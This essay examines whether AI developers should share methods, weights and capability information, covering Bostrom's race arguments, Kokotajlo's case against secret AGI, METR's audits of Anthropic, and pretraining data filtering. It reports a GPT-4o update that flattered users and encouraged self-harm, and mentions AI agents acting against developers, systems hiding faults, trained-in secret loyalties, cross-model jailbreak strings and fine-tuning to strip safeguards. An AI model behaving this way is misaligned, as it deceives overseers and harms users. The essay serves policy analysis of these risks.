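Bostrom considered the balance-of-power argument in 2016 and thought it had serious problems. Having many AIs doesn't guarantee that any of them will stay under human control or act in human interests. AIs might restrain one another without protecting us. Bostrom compared this to competition among modern humans, which did little for the other hominid species that once shared the planet with them.

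AIs built on the same published code might also share the same control flaw, so a failure that would have affected one system could affect all of them. Models from different developers have already shared weaknesses. The strings from Zou and colleagues, for example, worked on both Vicuna and GPT-3.5. Bostrom recognised that one developer's AIs might be even more alike than those of several developers, so he left open whether openness would make the world's AIs more or less varied.

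Even AIs without a shared flaw could cause trouble by interacting in unexpected ways. Bostrom gave the example of the "flash crash" of May 2010, when simple automated trading programs contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. More advanced systems could plan and coordinate, which might lead to new kinds of failure. A balance between AIs might also end if one made a breakthrough that the others could not match.

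Zuckerberg worries about this last possibility too. He writes that an AI improving itself might learn to get a hundred times more intelligence from the same electricity, and so surpass everyone else combined while using only a fraction of the world's computers. He answers that several labs might reach this stage at about the same time, and that they should build enough computing power to keep most of it working on people's own goals. But he also expects labs to fall behind unless they devote substantial computing power to self-improvement. This would create the pressure Bostrom warned about, where a careful lab has to keep up with the least careful one.

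Others doubt that the labs could control such systems at all. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which wants governments to pause advanced AI. He told Chan and Ortutay that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable.

Bostrom described conditions under which a balance among AIs might work. The AIs would need different goals, and none could be strong enough to take control, alone or in an alliance. They would compete to offer people good terms, as companies compete for customers. A state would also have to be strong enough to enforce the law among them. Without one, he thought people might end up like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which sought safety by attaching themselves to a powerful neighbour. Zuckerberg wants governments to stay stronger than those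 who misuse AI, but it is harder to say whether they could once superintelligence is available to everyone, including hostile states.

Having many powerful actors would also make global agreement harder. Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making body at the highest level, which can solve global coordination problems. A singleton could in principle be democratic, so someone can favour one while opposing rule by a small group. He thought openness made a singleton less likely, and that without one the world might be unable to stop the spread of a cheap, devastating weapon.

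His other example was digital minds, software whose own welfare might matter. Owners would profit from copying digital workers until each one earned only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware. If one country passed a law to protect these workers, their owners could easily run them in another.

Bostrom nevertheless accepted Musk's central claim that closer competition would make it less likely that a small group monopolises the benefits of advanced AI, and he called this effect "attractive". But he questioned who would gain influence instead. If computing power is scarce, publishing methods favours those who already own the most computers, mainly rich companies and governments. He thought some people might prefer this to rule by whichever lab happened to make a breakthrough, but it would still leave power very unequal.

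If computing power is plentiful and the last obstacle is an idea, openness could even help a small group win. Bostrom illustrated this with a model in which each researcher finds a given key idea at a rate of *r* per year. Over *y* years, a lone researcher finds it with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and a group of *n* researchers finds it with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*). If an AI needs *k* such ideas, the group is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely as the lone researcher to build it.

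Openness could shrink a large group's advantage over lone researchers in developing powerful AI. In a model Bostrom described, a lone researcher has a 1% chance of finding each idea the AI needs, and a group of twenty has about an 18% chance. If the AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, the group is about 6,000 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If two of the ideas are already public, the group is only about 18 times as likely. There may be many lone researchers and small teams, so openness could make it quite likely that one of them finds the final idea. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic. It also has less bearing on present conditions, since training the largest models takes far more computing power than a small team can usually afford.

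### Whether future people count equally

Bostrom's overall judgement also depends on whose welfare counts. He thought that if future generations matter as much as people alive today, the most important question is how openness affects existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. On that basis, he judged that a closer race would worsen the control problem and, on balance, the political problem too.

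Someone who gives much more weight to people now alive than to future generations has more reason to want AI soon. Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, and that superintelligence might greatly reduce the death rate. Suppose openness brought such a system one year earlier but raised the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The earlier arrival might save nearly 1% of the people now alive, while the added risk would kill 1% of them on average. These effects would roughly cancel out if only people now alive counted, but the added risk would be far worse if future generations counted equally, because extinction would also prevent them from ever living. A full year is a generous assumption, since Bostrom expected openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development.

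People alive today also have a stronger interest in the benefits being shared. A civilisation with superintelligence could be so wealthy that even a tiny fraction of its wealth would give a person nearly all the benefit they could get from money. Getting some share would then matter much more to that person than getting a large one. A close race makes it more likely that many people get a share. Bostrom therefore thought it more plausible that such a race would be desirable for people now alive, even though it also makes it harder for a developer to pause and make its system safe.

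## Should any kind of openness increase as AI becomes more capable?

The argument for becoming less open as AI advances applies to methods, source code and weights, because competitors and attackers can use them. It isn't a reason for a developer to say less about what its systems can do, what has gone wrong with them, or why it believes they are safe. Near the end of his paper, Bostrom judges each form of openness separately, and his conclusions differ between the short and long term for only some of them.

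| What a developer shares | Bostrom's verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good at any stage, unless it reveals too much else | Outsiders can spot errors and contribute work |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Projects with widely attractive goals gain support, and competitors have more reason to trust them |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare and supervise, but the race may intensify |
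| Scientific ideas and source code | Good early, probably harmful late | People benefit sooner, but late sharing makes the race closer |
| Data | Much like ideas and code | Sharing may also invade privacy, and many data sets suit only one application |

Bostrom argued for openness about safety partly because developers can deceive themselves. A developer soon finds out if its system doesn't work, but it can wrongly believe for a long time that the system is safe. Outsiders are more likely to question that belief. They may also care more about safety, which benefits everyone, while the developer gains most from a more effective product. Bostrom saw an exception for an unusually conscientious lab, because outsiders might dilute its focus on safety. But he warned that most groups will think they are unusually conscientious, so this is a poor excuse for secrecy.

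Krakovna similarly distinguishes technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals, forecasts and the membership of ethics boards. She agrees with Bostrom that sharing strategic information is probably good in both the short and long term. Within technical information, she considers papers and data safer to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from a description. This difference in safety is smaller now that AI systems can write much of the missing code.

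She also suggests that a developer could publish the code that specifies what a system is trained to achieve, but withhold the code that does the training. People could then check whether the goal reflects society's values without being able to build the system. Current language models are harder to separate this way, since their behaviour comes from vast amounts of text and many rounds of feedback. The nearest equivalent is probably for a company to publish the written rules it trains a model to follow. Outsiders would still need a way to check that the model follows them.

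### Why outsiders may need to know more later

A weak system has little effect on the world until its developer releases it, and then anyone can see what it does. A very capable system could affect the world months before release, because the company can use it in its own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, centred his argument on this point in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025. He defines AGI as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task.

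Kokotajlo guessed that companies usually announce a new ability three to nine months after they first have it. He expected them to keep AGI secret for longer, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and being shut down. Meanwhile, a few dozen people would check whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. If they overlooked a flaw that led the system to hide its faults, they might never be able to correct it. If they made the system obedient, they would have more power than any small group before them, and even well-meaning people might be tempted to abuse it.

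He had previously opposed openness because, much like Bostrom, he thought it would cause a close race that a careless developer would win. He changed his mind because he came to think the race was happening anyway. He also decided that he had oversimplified openness by treating it as a choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing. He now wanted the public to know what the latest systems can do, and scientists to be able to study them, without terrorists getting the weights.

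Kokotajlo proposed that once a company's systems reach a certain score on agreed tests, it should publish the results of its best internal models. It would also let at least ten thousand outside researchers use every model it was using internally, under close monitoring. It would publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and let its employees criticise this document without asking permission. Kokotajlo estimated that 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower would then go into checking the company's claims, though that range is a guess. He accepted that the same few people would still make the decisions, but they would have to make them in front of informed critics.

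The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a broader case against secrecy in his 1989 essay *The Weapon of Openness*. He was writing about military technology, and by openness he meant public access to the information needed for public decisions. A secret project can't easily consult outside experts, so he thought its members would tend to settle technical disputes by politics, choosing whatever suited or flattered the people in charge. He also argued that secrecy hides waste and favouritism, and that the whole organisation gets worse as staff carry these habits into later projects.

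Kantrowitz reversed the usual view of timing, arguing that secrecy brings quick gains because rivals can't copy the work, while its harm builds up slowly and is hard to see from inside. He thought a normally open society could use secrecy well in a short emergency because its scientists would bring the good habits they had formed in the open. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, fits this pattern. On this view, a lab that became secretive only for the last six months before completing a powerful system might do well, but one that did so several years before completion would have time to decay.

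Kantrowitz's essay has few examples and little evidence. Companies routinely develop products in secret without obvious decay, and some intelligence agencies and defence contractors have done secret work for decades. Secrecy may harm an organisation at a steady, tolerable rate, in which case his point about timing is wrong. His definition of openness is still useful. To decide how to regulate a powerful AI system, the public needs to know what the system can do and how it might fail, but rarely needs its weights.

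### Whether disclosure makes the race worse

The main objection is that information meant for the public also reaches competitors. If a lab announces that its system can do most AI research, other labs learn that this is possible and may spend more to catch up. Kokotajlo replied that competitors would already be racing about as hard as they could. He also expected the Chinese government to find out by spying, just as the Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while most of Congress did not know of it.

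This reply is more convincing about China than about other American companies, which may not have spies in the lab. It also supports some of his proposals better than others. A safety case can mostly explain why a system is under control without helping anyone build it. Access for ten thousand researchers is riskier, because some of them could use the model's answers to train another model. Monitoring would help, but Anthropic's accusations about distillation suggest that people can collect millions of answers before a company stops them.

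Even information that gives competitors no technical help might make them less careful. Bostrom cites a simple model he built with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman, in which openness about capabilities makes it less likely that anyone solves the control problem. Each team in the model has a level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is subtracted from its skill. The team with the highest remaining score builds the AI, and its safety level is the probability that the AI will not cause a disaster.

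Suppose two teams are each equally likely to have any skill level between 0 and 1, and each thinks losing would be as bad as a disaster. If both teams know both skill levels, the weaker one has nothing to lose by abandoning safety altogether. The stronger one must then choose a safety level no higher than its lead if it wants to win. The average lead is one third, so the AI is safe only a third of the time. But if neither team knows any skill level, even its own, each does best by choosing a safety level of one half. Any more safety would reduce its chance of winning by too much, and any less would make winning too dangerous. The AI is then safe half the time.

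Real labs do know something about their own skill, which makes the result less worrying. In the same example, a team that knows only its own skill, *c*, does best by choosing a safety level of *c*/2. The winner's skill averages two thirds, so its safety level averages one third, the same as when teams also know each other's skill. The extra danger in this example comes from teams learning their own skill, and learning each other's adds no further danger on average. These numbers change if there are more teams or if teams are less averse to losing.

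Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager later found that more information can make international technology races less dangerous under some conditions. This makes sense, because a lab that learns it is a year ahead has room to slow down, while one that learns it is level with a competitor has a reason to hurry. Labs can also estimate one another's abilities from released products, so disclosure mainly adds information about unreleased products. These models don't give a strong reason to hide capabilities from everyone, but they suggest that a lab should consider who will hear the news and how close the race is.

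### Publishing methods under an agreement

In 2025 Kokotajlo wanted companies to disclose capabilities, safety cases and access to models. By July 2026 he and five colleagues wanted them to disclose their methods too. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario called Plan A, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China to regulate the most advanced AI together.

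Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) explains that under Plan A, outsiders could see almost anything that a company's own researchers could see, including training code and designs, and could run the same experiments. The weights would stay locked away, even from the developer's researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

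Plan A involves the late sharing of methods that Bostrom warned against, and it would deliberately remove the leader's advantage. But a careful lab needs a lead only if others are free to go ahead without it, and under Plan A governments would examine the research and could agree to ban whatever looked too dangerous. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo put buying time first and making research transparent second. The plan also accepts that methods will spread, and is meant to get most further progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms.

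If the agreement fails, every company would already know the best methods, so the race could resume with many more competitors close to the front. Plan A includes "mutually assured compute destruction", named after nuclear deterrence, which might discourage a country from leaving the agreement, but everyone would keep the knowledge they had gained. Publishing methods late is therefore reasonable only when something strong already restrains the race, and a single lab can't provide that restraint by publishing its own work.

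Cotra thinks full transparency would make safety rules far easier to write and enforce. Outsiders would not have to guess in advance which facts would matter, and researchers at competing companies could point out violations as they happened. Companies would also find it much harder to train a "secret loyalty" into a model that a government or an army might rely on. But companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system in which auditors see private information and report on it publicly.

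### What happened when an auditor saw the evidence

Bostrom suggested in passing that a trusted neutral body might monitor progress at different organisations and help them coordinate. METR has come closest to filling this role, though it depends on companies to give it access. In early 2026 it studied the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed no information important to its conclusions.

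The companies still had much control over what METR learned. Cotra, who helped run the project, recalled that every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of AI acting against human wishes. METR could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail, though the answer might have raised concerns nobody had thought of. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group within METR could discuss all the evidence, and when others joined in, they quickly raised points the group had missed.

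That autumn METR investigated a more sensitive question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

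METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right, the public has an interest in seeing the evidence, because AI that speeds up AI research could leave much less time to prepare for the consequences.

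METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

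METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general index of AI ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less specialised for tests than other companies' models.

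Someone who saw only the public evidence could therefore reasonably infer a much smaller acceleration than METR did. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could suggest one sudden improvement followed by ordinary progress. The acceleration is clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models included. He also notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might stop the acceleration, which is probably the part forecasters most need.

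Anthropic's reason for the redactions is credible. METR had seen figures on how the company divides its computing power between stages of training, and a competitor could learn from them which investments are worthwhile. This is the kind of spillover that worried Bostrom. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping such figures secret, and outsiders can't check whether it removed more than it needed to. The contrast with METR's earlier report suggests that the problem will grow, because as AI takes over more research, evidence about danger will increasingly also be evidence about how to build better AI.

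The public still learned something from METR's access that Anthropic's own report had not disclosed. In that report, published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under 2 and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. The public wording, though not false, conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had.

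The difference mattered because Anthropic uses an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In its earlier review of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting reliable answers to such questions.

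In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that AI evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that others can check their conclusions, because there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether AI might escape human control. If evaluators keep their evidence private, companies could hire friendly ones without anyone noticing. She also points out that competitors learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents, since private exchanges are legally and socially difficult. Publishing the details of a monitoring system could therefore help every lab use a better one. Cotra, who works at METR, has a professional interest in independent evaluation, but the openness she recommends would also make METR's own mistakes easier to find.

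### What governments can require

METR could work at Anthropic only because the company agreed, but several American states now require some disclosure. OpenAI (2026) supports California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which it says emphasise transparency, public reporting on catastrophic risks and safety incidents, whistleblower protection, and accountability for developers who neglect safety.

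California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, while New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours. California also requires developers to send the state regular summaries of any catastrophic risks from using models internally. This requirement comes closest to addressing Kokotajlo's concern about secret systems, though the summaries go to officials and not to the public.

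Neither law requires developers to publish their weights or training methods, so the laws add little to the danger of a closer race. They also leave much of the problem METR encountered unsolved. California lets companies redact trade secrets from their public documents if they explain why, and a summary can omit uncertainty stated in a longer private report. An inspector with access to the original evidence could catch the omission. OpenAI wants Congress to go further and require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test the most capable models and monitor progress towards AI that improves itself. It also wants the federal rules to replace state laws on the same risks, so how much the public gained would depend on how much the federal rules made companies disclose.

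When information could help a competitor or an attacker, telling only a government is safer than telling everyone, but it doesn't remove the danger of concentrated power. Bostrom noted that openness about capabilities could help a government see when to take over an AI project, and he was unsure whether that would be good. Kokotajlo feared something closer to collusion, expecting a company with AGI to bring in the president, who would then have his own reasons to keep the secret and to treat anyone who revealed it as a traitor.

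It therefore matters which part of a government gets the information. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he wants members of Congress to see METR's full report. They could study the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors, and the president would not be the only elected official who knew about it.

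## What cannot be undone after a release?

A developer can't take back a model's weights after releasing them, because everyone who has downloaded them keeps them. Bostrom's plan to share early and close later therefore depends partly on how much of what a lab shared early stays in use after it stops sharing. A developer that starts by telling only a few officials about its system can still tell more people later.

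### What stays behind

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. In August, it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. It cannot undo that release, because people have downloaded the weights from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

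An old model can still do everything it could do on the day of its release, although it usually matters less each year because most people move on when a better one appears. It may even become more useful, since hardware gets cheaper and other people can improve the model. In January 2025, DeepSeek made several existing Llama models and Qwen models (the Chinese company Alibaba's open-weight family) much better at reasoning by training them on the outputs of R1. According to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), people had downloaded one of the improved Llama models 4.6 million times and one of the improved Qwen models 24.7 million times by May 2026.

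Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with about 200 more appearing every day, in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. Many are harmless, such as compressed copies or versions adapted to a particular language. But Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Hugging Face can delete such models from its site, though it struggles to find them all.

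A lab can't withdraw a published method. Some methods lose their value as better ones replace them, but others become the basis for later work. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and competitors have built on it ever since. People also keep the skills they learned by working with open models. Some of those skills go out of date, but the rest can be applied to any other developer's model.

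Tools built for an open model can also stay useful after its developer stops releasing models. In 2023 the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, a free program for running Meta's first Llama model on an ordinary laptop. It now runs Qwen and many other model families, so it doesn't depend on new models from Meta. A business that has built a product on an open model can keep using the same version for years, but it will probably want a newer one eventually.

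Of these effects, people's expectation of another release is the easiest for a developer to end, since it only has to stop releasing. But those people may then look for another supplier.

### The value of waiting

Economists have studied irreversible choices mainly in relation to nature. A government can decide next year to dam a valley it left alone this year, but it can't get the old valley back after building the dam. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that decision-makers have an extra reason to postpone such a choice if they will learn more about its consequences in the meantime.

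The same reasoning applies to a model's weights. Suppose a release brings benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 5% chance that the model proves dangerous and causes a loss of 300 in the second period instead. The developer will know by the start of the second period whether the model is dangerous, even without releasing it.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
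| Release now | 10 + (0.95 × 10) − (0.05 × 300) | 4.5 |
| Wait one period, then release only if the model is safe | 0.95 × 10 | 9.5 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |
| Release now, if a recall in time were possible | 10 + (0.95 × 10) | 19.5 |

In this example, waiting is better than releasing now, even though the model is 95% likely to be safe. The developer gives up a benefit of 10 in the first period but avoids an expected loss of 15 in the second. If it could recall the model in time, it would have no reason to wait, because the expected value of releasing now would rise by 15, from 4.5 to 19.5. A closed service gives a developer something close to that ability, as OpenAI had with GPT-4o.

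A developer that overlooked the chance to learn would wrongly release now. It would value a blind release in the second period at 9.5 − 15 = −5.5, conclude that the only alternative to releasing now is never releasing, and choose to release now because 4.5 is more than 0. The chance to learn raises the value of holding back from 0 to 9.5, an increase economists call the quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that it is never negative but doesn't always make waiting the right choice. Here, releasing at once would be better if the chance of danger were below 1 in 30, because the expected loss would then be less than the 10 lost by waiting.

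### When waiting is not worth it

The example assumes that nobody else will release an equivalent model. If a competitor will certainly release one in the second period, whether or not it is dangerous, then a developer who waits loses the first-period benefit of 10 and the world still faces the same risk. Waiting is then worth −5.5, while releasing now is still worth 4.5. If the competitor might not release a model, waiting is worth 9.5 minus 15 times the probability that it does, which is better than releasing now only if that probability is below one third.

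That threshold is low, given that open-weight models are only about three to seven months behind the best closed ones. But the calculation leaves out what people can do with the time. If they use the first period to fix software or prepare treatments, a dangerous release in the second period will cause less harm. Waiting would be better, even if a competitor were certain to release a model, as long as this preparation reduced the loss from 300 to below 100. The calculation can also mislead a group of developers. Two of them might each release a model because each expects the other to.

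The other assumption is that waiting will reveal whether the model is dangerous. If waiting reveals nothing, the developer should release now, because releasing now has a value of 4.5 and never releasing has a value of 0. Real tests give partial information. Suppose a test never raises a false alarm but misses some dangerous models. If nobody else is about to release an equivalent model, waiting for the result is better than releasing now only if the test catches more than two thirds of dangerous models.

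Sometimes people can learn about a danger only by taking the risk. Fisher and Hanemann discuss oil companies off the California coast, which have to drill to find out how much oil is there. When only an irreversible act can provide the information, there is a stronger case for doing at least some of it. But they point out that a few exploratory wells may be enough, and that research can often answer questions about environmental damage without any drilling.

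A developer can learn a lot by running a closed service first. It can also pay testers to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes before anyone else has the weights. But some uses will appear only after many people have altered the model. These may be good as well as bad, and the OECD notes that the harm from a cautious policy can be irreversible too. A research field that doesn't develop because nobody could get the weights may be hard to start later.

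### Where Llama's users went

A leading family of open models can lose its position, as Meta's Llama did to Qwen. Lambert and Brand followed about 1,500 of the main open-weight language models on Hugging Face. In August 2024, 44% of new altered versions were based on Meta's models. By February 2026, Meta's share had fallen to 11% and Qwen's had risen to 69%. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025 and had nearly twice as many by March 2026, with 942 million against 476 million.

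Use changed even faster than downloads. In January 2025, Meta's models handled 37.4% of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand counted on OpenRouter. By August, Meta's share of that count was zero, but the count covers only the ten most-used open models each month, so some people may still have been using Llama there. The share for Chinese models rose from less than 3% to more than 70% in fourteen months.

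Many researchers have also moved to Qwen. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined papers about language models and found that, among those that used only one model family and chose an open-weight one, about half used Qwen.

Downloads are an imperfect measure. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so automated tests that repeatedly fetch a small model inflate its total, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one. But Lambert and Brand found the same trend in altered versions and in tokens, so the counting method is unlikely to explain the trend.

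It is harder to say how much of the change Meta caused. Llama 4 disappointed many developers when it came out in April 2025, and Meta later began to keep some of its models closed. But Qwen was already gaining in late 2024, when Meta was still releasing popular models. Alibaba also offered Qwen in many sizes and updated it often. Qwen might therefore have overtaken Llama even if Meta had carried on as before.

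The change also didn't make the old Llama models disappear. Meta's models were still the basis for about a tenth of new altered versions through early 2026, even though Meta released little. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* puts the number of models built on Llama in mid-2025 at 27,000, and the August 2026 figures imply about 32,000. If Hugging Face counted the same way both times, people seem to have kept making new versions of Llama after most had moved to newer models.

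### Whether early openness makes later closure less effective

In the bachelor's thesis *What We Can Do Now About Superintelligence*, Max Reddel (2020) argues that a lab that plans to close later should not start open. The thesis applies the theory of path dependence, which describes how early steps in a process limit later ones. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, which people kept using partly because so many had already learned it. In Reddel's model of openness, AI development can get stuck at the most open extreme. Reddel therefore recommends sharing as little science, source code and data as possible from the beginning, while being fully open about safety techniques and goals.

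The model includes a bias towards openness, which makes the result less surprising. Closing has also been easier for individual companies than it is in the model, as Meta's closed AI models show. Lock-in to openness is more plausible for the whole field, because users can move to another supplier when one company closes. Early openness makes that move easier. Someone who has learned to fine-tune Llama and runs it with llama.cpp can switch to Qwen with little extra work, so a new supplier starts with potential customers and compatible tools.

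A lab that stops releasing its models and research may still stay ahead for a while, because its old weights and papers don't contain its newest discoveries. If no other developer can build a model equivalent to the one it withholds, the public will go without, even if many people would know how to use it. But if another developer can and will release an equivalent, closing mainly changes whose model people download. The Llama case is stronger evidence that users can switch models quickly than that Meta's early releases made later restrictions futile, because nobody has measured how much of today's competition comes from earlier openness.

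### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

A developer that can't recall a model's weights can try to limit the dangerous knowledge in them before release. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models from scratch without some biology texts. A program searched the training documents for a list of suspicious terms. The stricter version of the method removed every document with at least two of them, about 8% of the main collection. In the milder version, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

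The models had 6.9 billion weights each, which is small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on questions that are harmless in themselves but indicate knowledge relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the test. They were about as good as an unfiltered model at unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand.

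This is a large improvement over earlier methods but still a small obstacle. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that someone who already had suitable text could undo the safeguard with less than $100 of computing. Finding that text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the harmless research collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a dangerous one might require rare expertise.

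Maiwald and colleagues also tried filtering on protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins. Developers usually release the weights of such models. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their other abilities, and the effect grew with the size of the model. But about $80 of computing restored the lost ability in the largest model, which had 3 billion weights.

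Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, their filtered models did well on the biology questions. An additional safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of defenses they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages used together. The weakness may matter less when the information is easy to find, since a person could read it without the model.

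Casper and colleagues report that filtering works best on knowledge of a whole scientific field and poorly on general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abuse. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. This gap is serious because hacking is the field where open-weight models have recently caused the most concern.

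### Making weights resist fine-tuning

Developers can also train a model to be difficult to alter. Inventors of such methods often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues find that when other researchers attack the models, the protection lasts a few hundred fine-tuning steps at best. Methods that protect the model for longer tend to damage its general knowledge.

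A newer approach starts during the original training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed medical documents from the training text, and after every fifty ordinary training steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. In a model with about a billion weights, an attacker needed 20 times as much medical text to restore the lost ability as with filtering alone. In their smallest model, the attacker needed only three times as much, so the method may work even better in larger ones.

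Even with the 20-fold increase, the attacker needed only about 2.1 million tokens, roughly the length of fifteen novels. The leading open-weight models are hundreds of times larger than the biggest model in the experiment, and nobody yet knows whether the trend continues that far. Rathi and Radford, who also study filtering, are cautious for a similar reason. Their paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), recommends filtering as the safer option because safeguards added after training are still weak.

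### Licences and delays

A licence sets legal conditions on what people may do with a model. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) compares the terms of the main open models. Meta let companies use Llama free of charge only if they had fewer than 700 million users, while OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few restrictions. Apache 2.0 is also irrevocable, so OpenAI can't later withdraw the permission it gave.

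Licences work best against large companies, which a developer can identify and sue. They do little to restrain an anonymous criminal who runs a model at home. Researchers are developing statistical tests to show whether one model was derived from another, and Casper and colleagues think these could help with enforcement. But a developer usually has to learn of a breach before it can act, and a court order won't remove copies that no one can find.

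Some developers instead release the weights of an older model or a smaller version of their best one. In August 2026, for example, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open-weight models that it had distilled from its closed model Muse Spark (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). A smaller model is usually less capable, and waiting to release a model gives defenders time to prepare. A developer can also give access to a few selected users first, then offer a closed service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens.

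One technical way to extend the middle stage is to let people download most of a model but keep part of it on the developer's computers, so that the developer can still cut off access. Casper and colleagues warn that this makes the model slower to use, and that attackers can often reconstruct the missing part if it is small.

Delaying a release is most useful if the developer tests what the model could do after someone has altered it. A model can appear safe in tests of its original version even when a little fine-tuning would make it dangerous. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harmful purposes.

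## At what level of capability should a developer stop releasing or publishing?

Testing an altered model before release only helps if the developer knows which result would stop the release. The four main proposals base that threshold on how dangerous the model is in itself, how much danger it adds beyond what people can already get, how well society could cope, or how much computing power it took to train. These proposals can lead to different decisions about the same model.

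### Dangerous abilities

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for severe risks, sets an absolute capability threshold called "High". In biology, a model reaches this threshold if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. An absolute threshold has the advantage that it doesn't rise just because a competitor has released something.

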